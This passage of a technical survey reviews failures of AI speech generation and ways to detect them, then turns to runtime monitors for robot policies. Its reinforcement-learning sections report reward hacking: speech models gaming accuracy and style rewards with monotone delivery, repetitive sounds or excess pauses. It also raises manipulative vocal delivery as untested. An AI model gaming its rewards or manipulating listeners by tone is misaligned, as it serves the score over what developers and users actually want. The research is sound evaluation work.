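OpenAI didn't publish the mix. Its test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings, which seems more like a purpose-built set than ordinary traffic. In real use, the system presumably cuts off far fewer than one normal conversation in 24, since that rate would annoy a great many people. OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnects more non-English conversations than necessary, and called this a quality and usability issue.

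The perfect recall covers only "meaningful" deviations, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of samples. A classifier that misses none of 300 deviations could still have a true miss rate of about 1 percent.

### Music, advertisements and beeps

A check that compares voices has little to compare when the stray sound isn't a voice. On June 7, 2025, OpenAI upgraded Advanced Voice Mode to give it more natural intonation and listed two known problems in its *ChatGPT release notes*. Audio quality occasionally dropped slightly, including unexpected changes in tone and pitch, and the drop was more noticeable in some voices. The model also produced rare "hallucinations" that sounded like advertisements, gibberish or background music. The notes give no rate for either problem. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentions a user who heard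 an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, although OpenAI didn't serve any.

Training data is a plausible source of the stray sounds. Speech in podcasts and broadcasts often comes with music and advertisements, and a model that learns to continue such recordings may learn to produce those sounds too. *Random Music/SFX Realtime Model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, supports this explanation. The user Srmuhs reported random music and sound effects from gpt-realtime, a voice model for outside developers. Someone who was apparently an OpenAI employee replied that the company had removed data with background music from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and suggested trying a newer, smaller model. The thread doesn't establish whether the change solved the problem.

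In *Synthetic Censorship Tone Inserted by Cove TTS Voice in Non-Profane Text*, another user reported that ChatGPT's Cove voice sometimes added a beep, like the ones that cover swearing on television, when reading "OMG Clayton that's so damn clean!" aloud. This happened in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, although the beep was not in the text.

Generated speech can also include extra words that don't appear in its transcript. In the forum thread *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, developers reported that the transcript OpenAI's software returned looked fine while the audio contained unrelated speech. One recording contained more than twice as much speech as its transcript. Another switched from Russian to Japanese just after the transcribed words ended, and one developer sometimes heard the user's own voice. These anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but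 they show that the text a system returns with its audio isn't a reliable record of the sound.

An independent speech recogniser, run on the finished audio, would catch much of the extra speech, but it is less useful for music. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, on 600 music clips without speech, and all three OpenAI versions tested produced text for every clip. An evaluator who relied on such a transcript might conclude that the voice model had added a sentence when it had generated music.

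### GPT-Live and accents

Less is public about these failures in OpenAI's current voice models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes tests in which people tried to make the new full-duplex models misbehave with the system-level safeguards switched off. In early rounds, the models already followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation. But a model that refuses a request to imitate someone can still imitate the user's voice by accident. The card has no figures for accidental imitation, stray sounds or wrongly ended calls, so it doesn't show whether these have become rarer since GPT-4o.

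Accents have remained a problem across model generations. In 2024, testers heard GPT-4o speak languages other than English with a non-native accent, which OpenAI said could raise concerns about bias towards certain accents. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, it warned that the model might still have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. An October update added new voices for languages including French, Hindi and Korean and, according to OpenAI, made accents more natural.

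A transcript shows almost nothing of an accent, because the words are the same. If the accent is strong enough that it causes recognition errors, the transcript contains wrong words, which look like content errors.

### Measuring slow changes of voice

Generated voices can drift, as long videos do. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines speaker drift as a change in the apparent speaker within one utterance, even though the model has a fixed voice to follow.

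The usual measurement relies on speaker embeddings. A network that has learned to tell people apart converts a stretch of speech into a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Arrows for the same speaker point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b measures how well the directions agree:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, treated as arrows, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8.

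Lim, Woo and Kim (2026), in *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, used this method on 281 audiobook recordings of up to four minutes. Each model received the opening of a recording, about eight seconds on average, as a sample of the voice and then read the rest of the text. The researchers compared each part of the output with the sample and measured the word error rate, the share of words that differ between a speech recogniser's transcript and the intended text.

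| Speech | Similarity, first 30 seconds | Similarity, 180–210 seconds | Word errors, first 30 seconds | Word errors, 180–210 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 0.849 | 0.826 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Human reader, through the Mimi codec | 0.771 | 0.748 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.780 | 0.560 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| MOSS-TTS | 0.757 | 0.679 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| VoXtream2 | 0.734 | 0.595 | 3.6% | 9.8% |
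| VoXtream2, modified | 0.770 | 0.754 | 3.4% | 4.0% |

Qwen3-TTS's voice similarity fell by more than a quarter in three and a half minutes, while its word error rate stayed about as low as the human reader's, so the drift would not show up in a transcript. It may not show up in general quality ratings either, since listeners gave Qwen3-TTS 4.22 out of 5 for naturalness and audio quality, compared with 4.39 for the human recordings.

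Similarity scores need a human baseline because a real person's score also falls. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) found the same decline when it scored speech in two-second pieces, and concluded that the measurement causes part of it. The human reader in the table lost 0.023, so only about 0.2 of the drop for Qwen3-TTS needs another explanation.

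The embedding also depends on things other than who is speaking. Passing the human recordings through Mimi, the codec from Moshi, lowered their average similarity by 0.078, although the speaker was the same. MOSS-TTS's similarity fell by the same amount over the whole reading. A drop of this size could mean a noticeably different voice or just a slightly duller recording, and only listeners can tell which. *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026) uses two embedding models, which reduces the risk of depending on one network's quirks.

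A test can miss voice drift if it averages over the whole recording or checks only the beginning. *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (2026) reports that guidance meant to keep a voice steady could raise similarity at the beginning of an utterance but make later drift more likely. As with video, developers need to test speech at the length they intend to generate.

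Huang and colleagues instead compare neighbouring segments, so they need no sample of the original voice. They divide each utterance into three parts and measure the similarity between the first and second and between the second and third. This method suits sudden changes better than slow ones. If the voice embedding turned five degrees in the same direction from each segment to the next, every neighbouring pair would have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but after 18 such steps the similarity to the first segment would be zero.

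Their test set contained 128 samples, half with drift. The researchers made the drifting samples by joining or cross-fading clips of different speakers, which may not resemble the drift of a real model. They then gave the similarity scores to language models, which judged whether each sample had drifted. The best model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 90.7 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for a fixed threshold with the same embeddings. But the fixed threshold was a weak baseline, since flagging every sample in a balanced test set would score 66.7 percent. The paper also lists a higher threshold for the best model (0.96) than for the fixed-threshold method (0.90), which may explain some of the gap.

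### What holds a voice in place

Lim and colleagues traced part of the cause in VoXtream2, a model that starts speaking before it has received the full text. After 30 seconds of speech, they stopped the network from using the original voice sample but let it keep using at least 16 seconds of its own recent output. Similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.23 in the next ten-second window and stayed below 0.25. The test covered only eight utterances, but the drop was large.

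So VoXtream2 relies on the original sample throughout and can't use its own recent speech to maintain the voice. The sample's length is fixed, while the model's output keeps accumulating in the context. This also shows that a model doesn't necessarily adopt whatever voice it has just processed, which limits the explanation for GPT-4o's imitation. How readily a model does so probably depends on how its developers trained it to use a voice sample.

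The remedy requires no retraining. A network that uses attention gives each earlier piece of context a weight. Lim and colleagues add 1.5 to the raw score of every piece of the voice sample, which multiplies its weight by e^1.5, or about 4.5, before the network rescales the weights to total one. A sample that had 10 percent of the attention would then have about 33 percent. They also shorten the model's context from 50 seconds to 30. With both changes, similarity fell by 0.016 over the reading, slightly less than it fell for the human reader.

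When a model discards old context without protecting the voice, the voice can change even if word accuracy stays fairly stable. *Prosodic Boundary-Aware Streaming Generation for LLM-Based TTS with Streaming Text Input* (2026) includes a baseline that keeps only a sliding window of recent material. On long texts, its word error rate stayed fairly stable at 7.8 percent, but its speaker similarity dropped from 0.57 to 0.22. The paper attributes the drop to poor handling of sentence boundaries, which made the delivery drift from one segment to the next.

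### Skipped, repeated and unending speech

Speech models can also skip words, repeat them or fail to stop. These failures change the words, so an accurate transcript of the audio would reveal them.

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, gave speech models sentences that repeat one word up to 32 times in a row, such as "The dog was very very very big". Each sentence had a control of the same length with varied filler words in place of the repeats. With six or more repeats, the models spoke the right number of words in 18.2 percent of cases, compared with 94.3 percent for the controls. They said too few words more often than too many. In an extension with up to 128 repeats, the typical output for the longest sentences contained only 17 repeats.

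The controls show that length alone doesn't cause the failure. Exposure bias isn't a full explanation either, because F5-TTS, which generates the whole utterance at once by flow matching, also did much worse on repeated words than on controls (26 percent right against 86 percent). VITS, an older system, did no worse on repeats than on controls, though it was mediocre at both. Borodin and colleagues point out that VITS sets a duration for each piece of text, whereas F5-TTS sets only a total duration. A model without separate durations has to track which of many identical words it has reached.

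Length can still cause skipping in another way. VoXtream2 trained on 50-second extracts, which rarely had much text left to read near the end of the context. Lim and colleagues found that the model moved through the text at almost twice its normal speed there. When they let the context run past 50 seconds, it dropped 16.6 percent of the words. Changing the point at which the software clears old context didn't change where the speed-up began, so clearing the context wasn't the cause.

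Many speech models must generate a special stop token to end an utterance. If a model never generates it, the speech continues until the software reaches a length limit. In the repetition tests, 10.6 percent of outputs with repeated words and 5.6 percent of the controls hit that limit. Another baseline in the *Prosodic Boundary-Aware* paper instead stopped early, after producing garbled speech as the context grew.

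*Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes such errors as starting at one point and then spreading through the rollout. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) found that the model's uncertainty sometimes decreases while it repeats or drops characters, so a monitor that checks only for high uncertainty would miss some of the errors.

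A simpler check uses only timing. Baroudi and colleagues flag a clip if it lasts more than one second per word or is more than 50 percent longer than a human recording of the same text. One wrong word in the reference transcript raised the share of flagged clips from 1.1 to 14.4 percent for Qwen3-TTS, and to 65 percent when the transcript had only three words.

The researchers listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips and found real errors in 54 of the first group and three of the second. They report that the rule catches 95 percent of errors, but that figure holds only if half of all clips are flagged. If the rule flagged 40 clips in 1,000, then at the audited rates about 22 of those would contain errors, but so would about 29 of the 960 unflagged clips, and the rule would miss more than half of all errors. This is a rough estimate, because the error rate for unflagged clips is based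 on only three errors. The rule is weak at catching skipped words, because they make a clip shorter and it looks only for clips that are too long.

Evaluators can find skipped words by transcribing generated speech, but the results depend on the speech recogniser. Whisper writes text partly by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it handles unusual repetition poorly. Borodin and colleagues tested it on recordings with a known number of repeats. It returned nothing in 60 of 108 trials and typically about a quarter of the repeats in the rest. A simpler recogniser that labels the sound frame by frame, without a language model, typically found all the repeats. Some versions of Whisper instead add repeats. In tests of the faster "turbo" version, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* found that the worst 5 percent of transcripts contained at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio.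 An evaluator could therefore conclude that a voice model had repeated itself when the repetition was only in the transcript.

Developers can also look for errors by tracking which part of the text the speech model attends to as it generates speech. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance*, score how well text and speech stay aligned and use the score in training. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, instead intervene during generation. Their method detects an error shortly after it begins, returns to where it began and regenerates the passage under temporary constraints. For texts of more than 1,500 words, it cut the word error rate of a small Qwen3-TTS model from 35.2 to 3.4 percent in the worst of ten runs.

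## Failures of prosody when the words are correct

A generated voice can stay the same throughout and get every word right but still convey the wrong meaning. Suppose a hospital's phone assistant tells a patient, "I'm sure you'll be fine." The sentence is comforting in a slow, soft voice. A long, exaggerated "sure" makes it sound like mockery of the patient's worry. A fast, high, strained voice makes it alarming, because the speaker sounds frightened too. A speech recogniser would return the same five words each time, so the word error rate would be zero for all three.

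Stressing a different word can change a sentence's meaning. *EmphTTS* (Li, Rech et al., 2026) gives the example "Your appointment is on Tuesday". Stress on "Tuesday" rules out other days, stress on "your" rules out other people's appointments, and stress on "is" reassures someone who doubts it. An assistant correcting a caller's mistake has to stress the corrected word.

Li and colleagues tested whether four open text-to-speech systems could stress words on request. They marked the words to stress in 903 sentences, transcribed the generated speech, and used a separate model to detect which words were stressed. All four systems got more than 99.5 percent of the words right. Their F1 scores for emphasis were 0.26 for CosyVoice3, 0.32 for VoxCPM2, 0.41 for FishAudio-S2 and 0.63 for Qwen3-TTS. The test's reference recordings scored only 0.60, so the detector can't separate good systems from very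 good ones, but the lower scores of the first three systems do show that they often failed to stress the marked words.

### How training for accuracy flattens speech

Developers often refine a speech model with reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Word accuracy is a convenient reward because a speech recogniser can measure it millions of times without a human listener. Reliable automatic measures of prosody are much rarer.

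In September 2025, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, showed what a reward for accuracy alone can do. They trained Llasa-1B, a small open model that generates codec tokens, on 36,000 hours of Korean speech and then on 18 hours of one woman answering customer calls. This gave them a starting model with a natural conversational style, which they refined with a reward made from two measurements. The character error rate, c, is like the word error rate but counts characters. The other measurement, ℓ, is a negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the recogniser finds the speech a more probable match for the text. The reward, R, combines them:

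U_c = 1 − tanh(τ_c·c)

U_ℓ = exp(−ℓ/τ_ℓ)

R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ)

The constants τ_c and τ_ℓ control how quickly each part falls as errors increase. Each part is 1 at best and approaches 0 at worst. The last line is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. For example, if U_c is 0.1 and U_ℓ is 1, R is about 0.16, whereas an ordinary weighted average would be 0.46.

Pitch affects this reward only if it makes the speech easier or harder to recognise. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also magnifies small differences. It compares several readings of the same text and calculates an advantage for each:

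advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a lively reading earns a reward of 0.80 and a flat one earns 0.82. The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so their advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the rewards were 0.50 and 0.90. Training therefore favours a flat reading even if it is only slightly easier to transcribe. Shin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it follows from the formula.

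The evaluation tested the models on 50 phrases from real customer calls. In blind comparisons, 27 listeners cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a higher number means more wins against strong opponents.

| Model | Character errors | Listeners' Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
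| Rewarded for accuracy | 2.20% | 754 |
| Rewarded for accuracy and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Trained on listeners' choices, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Trained on listeners' choices, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Trained on listeners' choices, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The accuracy reward reduced errors by seven characters per thousand, but it also lowered the model's rating from listeners by 396 points. Under the usual Elo formula, that means listeners would prefer the starting model about 91 percent of the time. A plot shows that pitch varied less after training, though the paper doesn't quantify the change. Shin and colleagues describe the result as prosodic collapse into nearly monotone speech.

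This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The words became slightly clearer, but the developers wanted good speech and used accuracy only as a stand-in for it.

Shin and colleagues then tried to fix the monotone by adding a reward for sounding like the target speaker. They converted the cosine similarity s between speaker embeddings to U_s = (s + 1)/2, and weighted the three parts of the reward 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for likelihood and 0.2 for similarity. Similarity rose, but the model often failed to generate the stop token after speaking the text. The extra sound probably accounts for much of the 43 percent error rate. Listeners still rated this model above the monotone one.

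The researchers suggest that the model had partly "hacked" the new reward. That is possible, but they don't show that endless outputs earned higher rewards, and extra characters should have lowered U_c. Unstable training could also explain the failure. Either way, rewarding speaker similarity was unlikely to fix flat intonation, because a speaker embedding mainly reflects who is speaking.

### The same pattern with other rewards

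One Korean voice and 50 phrases are weak evidence alone, but *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in Mandarin. Their model reads lines from television dramas in a style that fits a description of the scene and character. They trained versions with a reward for accuracy, a reward for style, or both. Then 48 trained annotators rated how well the delivery suited the role, from 0.5 to 5.

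| Training | Character errors | Automatic style score | Annotators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings only | 3.3% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| Then rewarded for accuracy | 0.8% | −4.752 | 2.33 |
| Then rewarded for style | 61.1% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| Then rewarded for both | 1.1% | −4.636 | 3.58 |

A reward that includes style can fail as badly as one that omits it. The accuracy reward produced the fewest errors but flatter speech, as in the Korean experiment. The style reward produced the highest style score but the worst speech, because the model learned to end its lines with repetitive sounds that raised the score.

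Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, report that speech models also tend to slow down during reinforcement learning because slower speech is easier for the recogniser, but they don't give a figure for the slowdown. Listeners might welcome slightly slower speech, but how easily the recogniser handles it isn't a good guide to how slow it should be.

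Slow speech is the goal for some listeners. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (June 2026), Han, Chen and colleagues tried to teach a Cantonese model to speak to older adults. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once as if to an older person and once like a newsreader. The researchers trained a reward model to score the elder-directed speech above other speech. The training reward was the harmonic mean of this score and a measure of pronunciation, so that the model couldn't easily sacrifice one for the other. Eight Cantonese speakers aged 66 to 83 then rated ten utterances from each system on a five-point scale.

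| Speech | Silence | Total length | Older listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' recordings | 5.4 s | 19.3 s | 3.45 |
| Imitation of recordings only | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 3.55 |
| Then fixed reward model | 11.5 s | 27.6 s | 2.70 |
| Then updated reward model | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 3.78 |

Silence made up 42 percent of the speech generated with the fixed reward model, compared with 28 percent of the professionals' recordings. The professionals pause more than newsreaders, so the reward model had learned a real feature of their speech. But its training data contained no examples with far too many pauses, so it didn't learn how much pausing was too much. In one example, it scored two overlong generated readings at about 3.5 and 3.7, and the professional's reading at 2.7.

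Pronunciation also got worse than after imitation alone, with syllable errors rising from 9.9 to 11.6 percent, so the harmonic mean didn't prevent this. Eight listeners are too few for precise ratings, but the doubled silence doesn't depend on those ratings.

### Adding the missing qualities to the reward

To stop the slowdown, Gao and colleagues penalize readings whose length differs from the median of their group. If a reading has n tokens and the median is m, the extra term is:

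R_duration = −|n − m| / m

If the median reading is 100 tokens long, a reading of 130 tokens would lose 0.3 from its score. This penalty reportedly kept the speech from slowing and, in Chinese, slightly reduced the word error rate, from 3.38 to 3.33 percent. However, it compares readings only with one another. If training gradually slowed all of them to about 130 tokens, the median would rise to 130 and the penalty would disappear. The penalty also depends only on total length, so a reading with a pause in the wrong place can score as well as one with a pause in the right place.

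Another term rewards variety. For reading oᵢ in a group of G readings:

R_diversity = (1/G)·Σⱼ dist(oᵢ, oⱼ)/|oᵢ| + std(F₀)

Here, dist counts the token edits needed to turn one reading into another, |oᵢ| is the reading's length, and std(F₀) is the standard deviation of its normalized pitch. Rewarding pitch variation directly discourages a monotone. Gao and colleagues say that it gave the best results in listening tests, but they publish no listening scores, and the Chinese word error rate rose slightly to 3.41 percent. The term rewards any variation, including random pitch changes or a cheerful tone for bad news.

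Ren and colleagues instead score a reading by how well it matches an actor's recording of the same line. They give a large audio language model the text, the generated reading and the text again, then measure how well it predicts the actor's recording as the next sound. If the generated reading has the same style, the recording should be easier to predict. The score, called mean continuation log-probability (MCLP), is the average log-probability of the recording's audio tokens. A gate removes the entire reward if the character error rate (CER) exceeds 20 percent:

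R = 0 if CER > 0.2

R = MCLP + 15 − 10·CER otherwise

With the average values in the table, the model trained on both rewards would get a reward of 15 − 4.64 − 0.11, or about 10.25. On style alone, the garbled model would score higher, 10.41 against 10.36, but the gate reduces its reward to zero because its speech isn't intelligible enough.

In a separate test with 32 expert listeners, the reading with the higher MCLP score also got the higher human rating more than 80 percent of the time when the scores differed by more than 0.1. For small differences, agreement was close to chance. The method needs a recording of every training line and treats that recording as the right answer, so a different but equally good delivery would probably score lower.

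Alibaba's Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, combine several of these ideas in a commercial system:

R = λ₁·R_content + λ₂·R_duration + λ₃·R_diversity + λ₄·R_prosody

The content term measures recognition accuracy, the duration term discourages extreme lengths, and the diversity term discourages mechanical delivery. The prosody term rewards plausible pauses and steady progress through the text. Each λ is a weight. Xiang and colleagues found that pushing error rates lower "consistently comes at the expense" of naturalness and expressiveness, so they stopped short of the lowest error rate they could reach.

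The company doesn't publish the weights or test the terms separately, so nobody outside it can tell which term prevents the collapse. The system calculates this reward from tokens, before a second network turns them into sound. That makes training fast, but the reward can't detect flat pitch that the second network introduces. The second network's own reward covers speaker similarity, intelligibility and audio quality, but not prosody.

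A narrower reward can target a single aspect of prosody. EmphTTS generates speech by flow matching, with a separate network that chooses the length of the utterance. Li and colleagues trained only that network, using 16 candidate lengths for each text and this reward:

R = −3·(word error rate) + (speaker similarity) + (emphasis accuracy)

Emphasis accuracy gives equal weight to stressing the marked words and leaving the others unstressed. The emphasis F1 score rose from 0.67 to 0.75, measured with a different detector from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to exploit the training detector. A version without the length network that slowed all speech by about a tenth scored 0.71, so the gain came from more than a slower pace. Yet listeners who compared EmphTTS with Qwen3-TTS, which had scored only 0.63, were almost evenly split. The reward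 also assumes that the right words have been marked, and if they haven't, the system will stress the wrong ones.

### Learning from listeners

Shin and colleagues also replaced the automatic reward with people's choices. They generated pairs of readings, asked listeners which they preferred, and trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β·[Δ_new − Δ_old])

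Δ = log P(preferred reading) − log P(rejected reading)

σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the choices count. Δ_old comes from the model before the round and Δ_new from the model in training. At first they are equal, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. It falls as the model makes the preferred reading more likely relative to the rejected one. Each of the three rounds used 200 new pairs, a small number by the standards of AI training.

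Listeners rated speech from all three rounds of DPO far above the monotone model's. But training began from a model that already had natural prosody, so the experiment shows that DPO can avoid a collapse without showing whether it can repair one. Only the second round beat the starting model. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56 percent of comparisons, which could easily be chance with roughly 130 votes per system. Listeners also judged isolated sentences for natural pitch and flow, so a pleasant reading could win even if its tone would have been wrong for the caller.

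Han and colleagues kept an automatic reward but updated it as the model changed. They repeatedly added the model's latest outputs to the reward model's training data, marked as better than the ordinary speech but worse than the professionals' recordings. The reward model could then learn that speech with too many pauses isn't expert speech. After this procedure and further training on new texts, silence returned to 5.4 seconds, syllable errors fell to 7.5 percent, and the listeners' rating rose to 3.78. The reward model still measures only how closely speech resembles that of a few professionals, not whether older listeners understood or remembered it.

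### How expressive current systems are

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) tested five voice systems from 2025 with 1,001 spoken requests, covering more than 100 features such as whispering, hesitation and sarcasm. Depending on the request, the system had to read a sentence in a given manner, change manner partway through (for example, from happy to sad), or reply to someone whose tone mattered. An AI model judged the responses.

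Changing manner within a sentence was the hardest task, with an average score of 57 out of 100, compared with 66 for keeping to one manner and 69 for replying. When the judge compared English readings on this task with those of Google's Gemini Audio, OpenAI's GPT Audio earned 53 percent of the available points and Qwen3-Omni-Realtime earned 5 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training data contains few clear changes of manner within an utterance.

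A test of requested styles doesn't show how a system speaks when nobody has specified a style. *SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 5,419 extracts from recorded English conversations, each ending in a question, and compared seven systems' spoken answers with the other person's actual answer. In the table, the audio quality score is an automatic estimate of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. Pitch variation is the standard deviation of normalized pitch. Arousal is how energetic or agitated a voice sounds, and the last column shows the correlation between the question's arousal and the answer's, where 1 is perfect.

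| Speaker | Audio quality | Pitch variation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.22 | 0.321 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4.11 | 0.299 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.34 | 0.219 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4.19 | 0.176 | −0.02 |
| GPT-realtime-2 | 4.27 | 0.164 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.72 | 0.161 | 0.19 |
| Mini-Omni | 3.92 | 0.128 | −0.02 |
| GPT-audio-1.5 | 4.36 | 0.118 | 0.11 |

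GPT-audio-1.5 had the best audio quality score and the lowest word error rate, but it also had the least pitch variation, a little over a third of the human figure. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came close to human variation, so flat delivery is avoidable. Most systems matched the question's valence (how positive or negative it sounded) better than its arousal (how excited it sounded). They might answer an excited question in a positive tone but with little excitement.

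These measurements are all automatic, and Thebaud and colleagues have not yet checked them against listeners' judgements. The preset voices may limit how far pitch can vary. Human behaviour isn't always the right target, since an assistant that matched a furious caller's agitation would make things worse.

Whether a voice is too flat also depends on whose speech it is compared with. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) measured pitch, speaking rate and pauses in over 4,000 hours of English conversation. Its method compares a generated voice with comparable human speakers and flags any measurement below their 5th percentile or above their 95th. If the comparison is fair, the method should flag about 10 percent of real human speech.

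When calm human speech was compared with everyone's speech, 21 percent of it was flagged for unusual pitch variation. That fell to 10 percent when it was compared only with other calm speech. Comparing highly aroused speech only with other highly aroused speech reduced the figure from 16 to just under 10 percent. Developers can also use the direction of each deviation to tell whether a voice is too flat or too lively.

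Tests of the method have so far used only human recordings. The method may also miss delivery that doesn't suit the situation, because it checks only whether people ever speak that way. If an evaluator estimates arousal from the generated reply itself, a flat answer to an emergency call would count as calm speech and could pass as normal.

Listeners also rate prosody lower than pronunciation. Native speakers of 20 Chinese dialects rated the pronunciation of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS as perfect in 93.5 percent of cases, but its prosody as perfect in only 68.1 percent. The prosody faults in the other cases were all mild. The system ranked first on an independent leaderboard of listeners' preferences in July 2026, although its lead over the next system was within the margin of error.

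A Turing test is harder to pass because listeners must mistake the machine for a person. *Human or Machine?* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, collected 2,968 judgments of conversations involving nine speech-to-speech systems, and none passed. The researchers also played conversations in which synthetic voices read scripts very close to real human dialogue. Listeners judged these to be human less often than recordings of real people, so they could sometimes detect the synthetic voices themselves. But these conversations passed as human more often than those of most of the nine systems, which suggests that the systems also fall short in understanding speech, staying in role and reasoning about the conversation. Failing a Turing test isn't necessarily a fault in a product, since an assistant can have a suitable tone without passing for human.

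### Inappropriate and manipulative delivery

SpeechParaling-Bench gives clear examples of emotionally inappropriate replies that ignore information in the user's voice. A user says, with obvious sarcasm, "Look at what you've done, truly 'perfect' isn't it?" and Gemini Audio replies that it is glad the user thinks so. Another user laughs about a class monitor's funny speech, and the system answers flatly that a good speech can leave a deep impression.

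Liu and colleagues examined all 67 of the system's failures in 190 such conversations in Chinese. They attributed 29 of them, or 43 percent, to neglected vocal cues. The rest involved stock replies, misunderstood intentions or a failure to take part in the scene. The evidence is thin because it comes from one system and one language, with requests in synthetic voices. It shows how these failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often real users encounter them.

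SPEARBench offers broader but less direct evidence. An automatic model rated how well the emotion of each answer suited the question, the situation and the relationship between the speakers. Human answers averaged 11.10, and the systems' averages were all significantly lower, ranging from 9.21 to 10.91. But the scale has no fixed meaning, so we can't tell from the scores how many replies a person would find hurtful or strange.

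None of these benchmarks measures manipulative delivery, such as an urgent tone that rushes a customer into a purchase or a wounded tone that discourages a user from ending a call. SPEARBench rates honesty, among other attitudes, but a manipulative speaker would try to sound honest. Ren and colleagues warn that people could use expressive speech to deceive, but do not test whether it makes deception more effective.

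Preference training could also accidentally encourage manipulation if listeners favour voices that flatter or reassure them regardless of the facts. Listeners in the Korean experiment judged only how natural the speech sounded, so their ratings don't show whether this happens. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary only the delivery of the same words and record what listeners then believe or decide to do.

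## Failures in robot motion and their detection at run time

Unlike a speech model, a robot can see the result of its last movement before it plans the next one. If its policy generates commands in chunks of 16 and replans after every eight, the last eight commands of each chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the next, so the policy plans those moments twice. Developers use chunks partly because they can keep small errors from compounding, but the overlap is also useful. Several runtime monitors, which check a model's output as it appears and can raise an alarm or stop it, compare the two plans.

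### Erratic and steady failures

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) divides failures into two groups that need different monitors. In an erratic failure, successive plans conflict. For example, the policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then the right, then the left again, and the arm may hit it. The monitor has to raise an alarm quickly in such cases.

In the other group of failures, the robot's motion looks steady. The robot may hesitate in front of an object while its commands barely change, or drift slowly away from its task. It may also move smoothly towards the wrong goal and set an object down in the wrong place. *SAFE* (2025) includes simulated runs in which a policy misses its grasp but still makes the placing movement.

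Agia calls these task-progression failures and argues that they don't need an immediate response. That seems right for a stalled arm, but less so for one smoothly lowering a full cup past the edge of a table.

### Comparing overlapping plans

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, runs two detectors in parallel. The first, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), checks for erratic behaviour. At every replanning step, it samples a batch of possible action chunks from the policy instead of one, and measures the statistical distance between the previous batch and the new one over the time steps they share. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

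STAC uses batches because a healthy policy may have two good plans. If the policy goes left half the time and right half the time, two single samples will disagree in half of all comparisons even though nothing has changed. Two large batches would both contain an even mix, so the distance between them would be close to zero.

Drawing a batch of chunks takes time, so *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the chunk that the robot receives anyway. Its temporal consistency error is the mean squared difference between the commands that two overlapping chunks give for the same time steps.

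### A worked example

In this example, each position is a single number, the gripper's sideways distance from a post in centimetres, positive to the right. Each chunk holds eight positions, and the robot executes four before it replans. The table shows the four moments that the old and new chunks both cover, with two possible versions of the new chunk.

| Moment | Old plan | New plan A | New plan B |
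|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | −3 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

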